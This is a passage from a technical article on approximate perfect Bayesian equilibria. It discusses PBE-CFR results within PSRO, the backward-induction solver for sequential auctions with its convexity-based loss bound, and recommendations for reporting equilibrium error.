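The regrets are around a thousandth of the typical payoff of about 10, which is accurate enough for many purposes. At the 1/√T rate, ten times as many rounds should cut them by a factor of 3.2, but they fell by only 30% in the smaller games and 15% in the larger ones. About four fifths of the improvement came between 500 and 1,000 rounds. A fixed remainder like the ones in the two worked examples would produce this pattern, but so could strategies that keep cycling.

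A low average can also include a few bad results. If 12 of the 1,200 models had a worst local regret of 0.73 and the rest had none, the average would be the same 0.0073. Konicki and colleagues do not report how the regrets were distributed.

The choice of game makes the test easier in one respect, because player 1 knows no more about the hidden outcome than player 2 does and so cannot reveal anything about it by acting. All nodes in player 2's information set follow the same actions, and Bayes' rule gives each outcome its original probability whatever the strategies are. Signaling is the main reason beliefs and strategies are hard to find together, and models that preserve this flow of information contain none. The results are therefore weak evidence about games like beer-quiche.

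The same feature might explain a fixed remainder. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and player 1's current strategy never takes some action. In step 4, player 2 then treats the three outcomes as equally likely after that action and learns to respond to this belief. The final beliefs return to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so a different response may be better.

PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR on the same models, but the times were of the same order of magnitude. Most of the extra work is rebuilding the plausibility order, which means comparing the actions that a strategy uses at each node with those it doesn't. With ten actions, there are at most 5 × 5 = 25 comparisons per node. Total running time grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds, the number of nodes and the square of the largest number of actions. A full PSRO run, including the construction of the models,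 needed 2 or 3 gigabytes of memory on a single processor core.

### Using the equilibrium to build better models

In PSRO, the networks learn to play against the solution found in the first step. A Nash equilibrium may prescribe poor play in parts of the model that it never reaches, so the networks would train against opponents who respond badly there. Konicki and colleagues tested whether a perfect Bayesian equilibrium works better. They ran PSRO with CFR and with PBE-CFR in the first step, at 500 rounds each. In both cases, they judged the model by using CFR to find a Nash equilibrium of it and measuring the regret of those strategies in the full game.

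In one of the two full games, the players negotiated over a pool of items. They had private values for the items and private outside offers, made alternating proposals for up to five rounds, and could disclose whether their outside offer was high or low. Neither solver was clearly better over 25 trials. CFR did slightly better when PSRO could add actions at four information sets at a time, and PBE-CFR did slightly better when PSRO could add them at eight.

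The other game was a Goofspiel variant in which both players see the chance outcome but player 2 does not see player 1's action until the stage ends. Here PBE-CFR mostly had lower regret than CFR, but this result comes from only five trials per setting.

Konicki and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much hidden information the models contain. In the negotiation models, many information sets had only one node, so beliefs mattered little. The Goofspiel models had more sets with several nodes. But beliefs may not be the reason for the advantage. Everything that happened in earlier stages of this Goofspiel variant is public, so each stage of the full game starts a subgame. Subgame perfection is therefore enough to rule out bad play after an unexpected action. The same researchers had earlier found that PSRO also reached good models faster with subgame-perfect equilibrium than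 with Nash equilibrium. Comparing the two refinements in a game with signaling would show whether beliefs add anything.

### Why auction rounds cannot be solved separately

Suppose three bidders each want one of two identical items. The seller offers the items one after the other in sealed-bid auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. The seller announces the winning bid after the first sale. Each bidder's value for an item is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

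If there were one item, each bidder would bid two thirds of their value in equilibrium. With two items, they bid only one third of their value in the first round, because losing leaves them a second chance. In the second round, the two remaining bidders bid half their value. First-round bids therefore depend on the profits that bidders expect in the second round.

Second-round bids also depend on the first-round strategies, because those strategies determine what the winning bid reveals. If the winning bid was 0.2, everyone concludes that the winner's value was 0.6 and that the remaining values are lower. Suppose a bidder with a value of 0.9 bid too little and lost. The one remaining rival has a value below 0.6 and will bid less than 0.3, so a bid of 0.3 is sure to win, and the usual bid of 0.45 would waste money. If bidders in equilibrium instead bid half their value in the first round,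 the same winning bid would mean that the rival's value is below 0.4, and a second-round bid of 0.2 would be enough.

Thoma and colleagues break this circle by solving a simplified auction, with one bid per range of values and a fixed rule for beliefs after unexpected bids. Bidders base their bids on their own value and a public belief state, which describes what everyone knows about the others. If there are three bidders with ten ranges each, and the seller announces all bids, the first round can lead to at most 10³ = 1,000 combinations of ranges. The algorithm can then work backward:

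1. For every public belief state in the last round, find strategies that are best responses to one another, and record each bidder's expected profit.
2. Move back one round. For each possible set of bids, work out the belief state that would follow, and add the recorded profits to those of the current round.
3. Solve this round as if it were a single auction, and repeat until the first round.

To solve a single round, the algorithm calculates each bidder's best response to the others' current strategies, updates the strategies and repeats. This procedure does not always converge, and the simplified auction differs from the real one, so Thoma and colleagues treat the result only as a candidate equilibrium.

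The rule for unexpected bids matters more here than in most game trees. A bidder with ten ranges uses at most ten different bids in a given situation, so almost every possible bid is off the equilibrium path. Suppose a bidder bids 0.10 in one range and 0.15 in the next. The other bidders could interpret a bid of 0.12 as coming from either range, or from neither, and a bidder considering that bid has to know which interpretation they will choose.

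### Bounding the loss over infinitely many values

The verification phase checks how much a bidder could gain by changing strategy in the original auction, where any bid is allowed. It has to cover infinitely many possible values and bid histories. Thoma and colleagues make this manageable by proving a bound, using the shape of the bidders' profits.

For any fixed plan of bids, a bidder's expected profit is their value multiplied by the probability of winning, minus the expected payment, so it is a linear function of the value. The profit from the best plan is the maximum of many such linear functions, so it is convex. Within a range of values where the bidder's strategy is constant, the profit from that strategy is linear. The loss is the best plan's profit minus the strategy's profit, so it is also convex within that range. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends,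 so it is enough to check the loss at the ends of each range.

A single auction with one rival illustrates this. The rival's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rival bids half of it. A bidder with value x who bids b wins with probability 2b. The best bid is x/2, for an expected profit of x²/2. Suppose the bidder's strategy is to bid 0.225 for every value from 0.4 to 0.5. The loss is then

x²/2 − 0.45 · (x − 0.225) = (x − 0.45)²/2.

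The loss is zero in the middle of the range and 0.00125 at both ends. Dividing the range in half and choosing the best bid for each half would cut the largest loss by three quarters.

The limits on what a bidder can gain in each round add up. If no bidder can gain more than 0.001 by changing only the current bid, whatever has happened so far, then no bidder in a two-round auction can gain more than 0.002 by changing both bids.

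Thoma and colleagues prove the bound, but they can only estimate its value for a particular set of strategies. Their program looks for the best bid with pattern search, which tries bids near the current one, moves whenever it finds an improvement and takes smaller steps when it doesn't. The search can miss a better bid further away, and the program then underestimates the loss. The program also estimates expected profits from random samples. If a bidder's profit has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of a million samples still has a standard error of 0.0003. Using the same samples to compare two bids reduces this error, because much of the randomness affects both.

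The algorithm reproduced known solutions for sequential sales, with and without a minimum price, and for procurement auctions, in which suppliers compete to offer the lowest price. Thoma and colleagues also applied it to a new kind of sequential auction, in which a bidder may value several items together at more or less than the sum of their separate values. A bidder who wants two items as a pair risks winning the first but losing the second.

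A small estimated loss is stronger evidence than a small ex-ante regret, because the estimate covers bidders in situations that the strategies never produce. However, a different rule for unexpected bids could give a different loss for the same strategies.

### Reporting an approximate equilibrium

The two methods differ on four points that any report should state, because the phrase "approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a result.

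| | PBE-CFR | Sequential auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Bonanno's, but with Bayes' rule required only on the path | PBE with public belief states |
| Worst local regret | 0.0073 and 0.0096 on average, with payoffs of about 10 | An estimated bound on the loss over all values and histories |
| Beliefs off the path | Equal division during the run, Bayes' rule applied to the average strategies at the end | A fixed rule, chosen before solving |
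| Error | Calculated for each game, but the general bound is invalid | Bound proved, but its value estimated by search and sampling |

The choice of definition matters most when the strategies give some actions probability zero. If the strategies give every action positive probability and the beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, they meet all the consistency conditions for finite games, including Kreps and Wilson's. Rounding tiny probabilities to zero leaves some beliefs undetermined by Bayes' rule, so anyone reporting a result should say whether the solver rounded and, if it did, recheck the result.

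Researchers should report the largest regret at any information set, alongside the range of payoffs. If they test many games, they should give the regret in the worst game as well as the average. They should also state whether they tested changes to single actions or to whole plans, because small gains from single actions can add up over several moves.

Running the solver again from a different starting strategy helps check beliefs at information sets that play almost never reaches. If such a belief changes while the strategies stay the same, it depends on the starting strategy, and anyone reporting the results should note this.

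A calculated error, a proved bound and a sampled estimate support different conclusions. If the game tree is small enough to store, a program can calculate every local regret, up to rounding error, without relying on a convergence theorem. For the zero-sum example, a proper report would say that player 2's local regret after an entry is 0.38, with payoffs between 0 and 12, and that the belief comes entirely from the first three rounds, so readers would know that running the algorithm for longer will not help.
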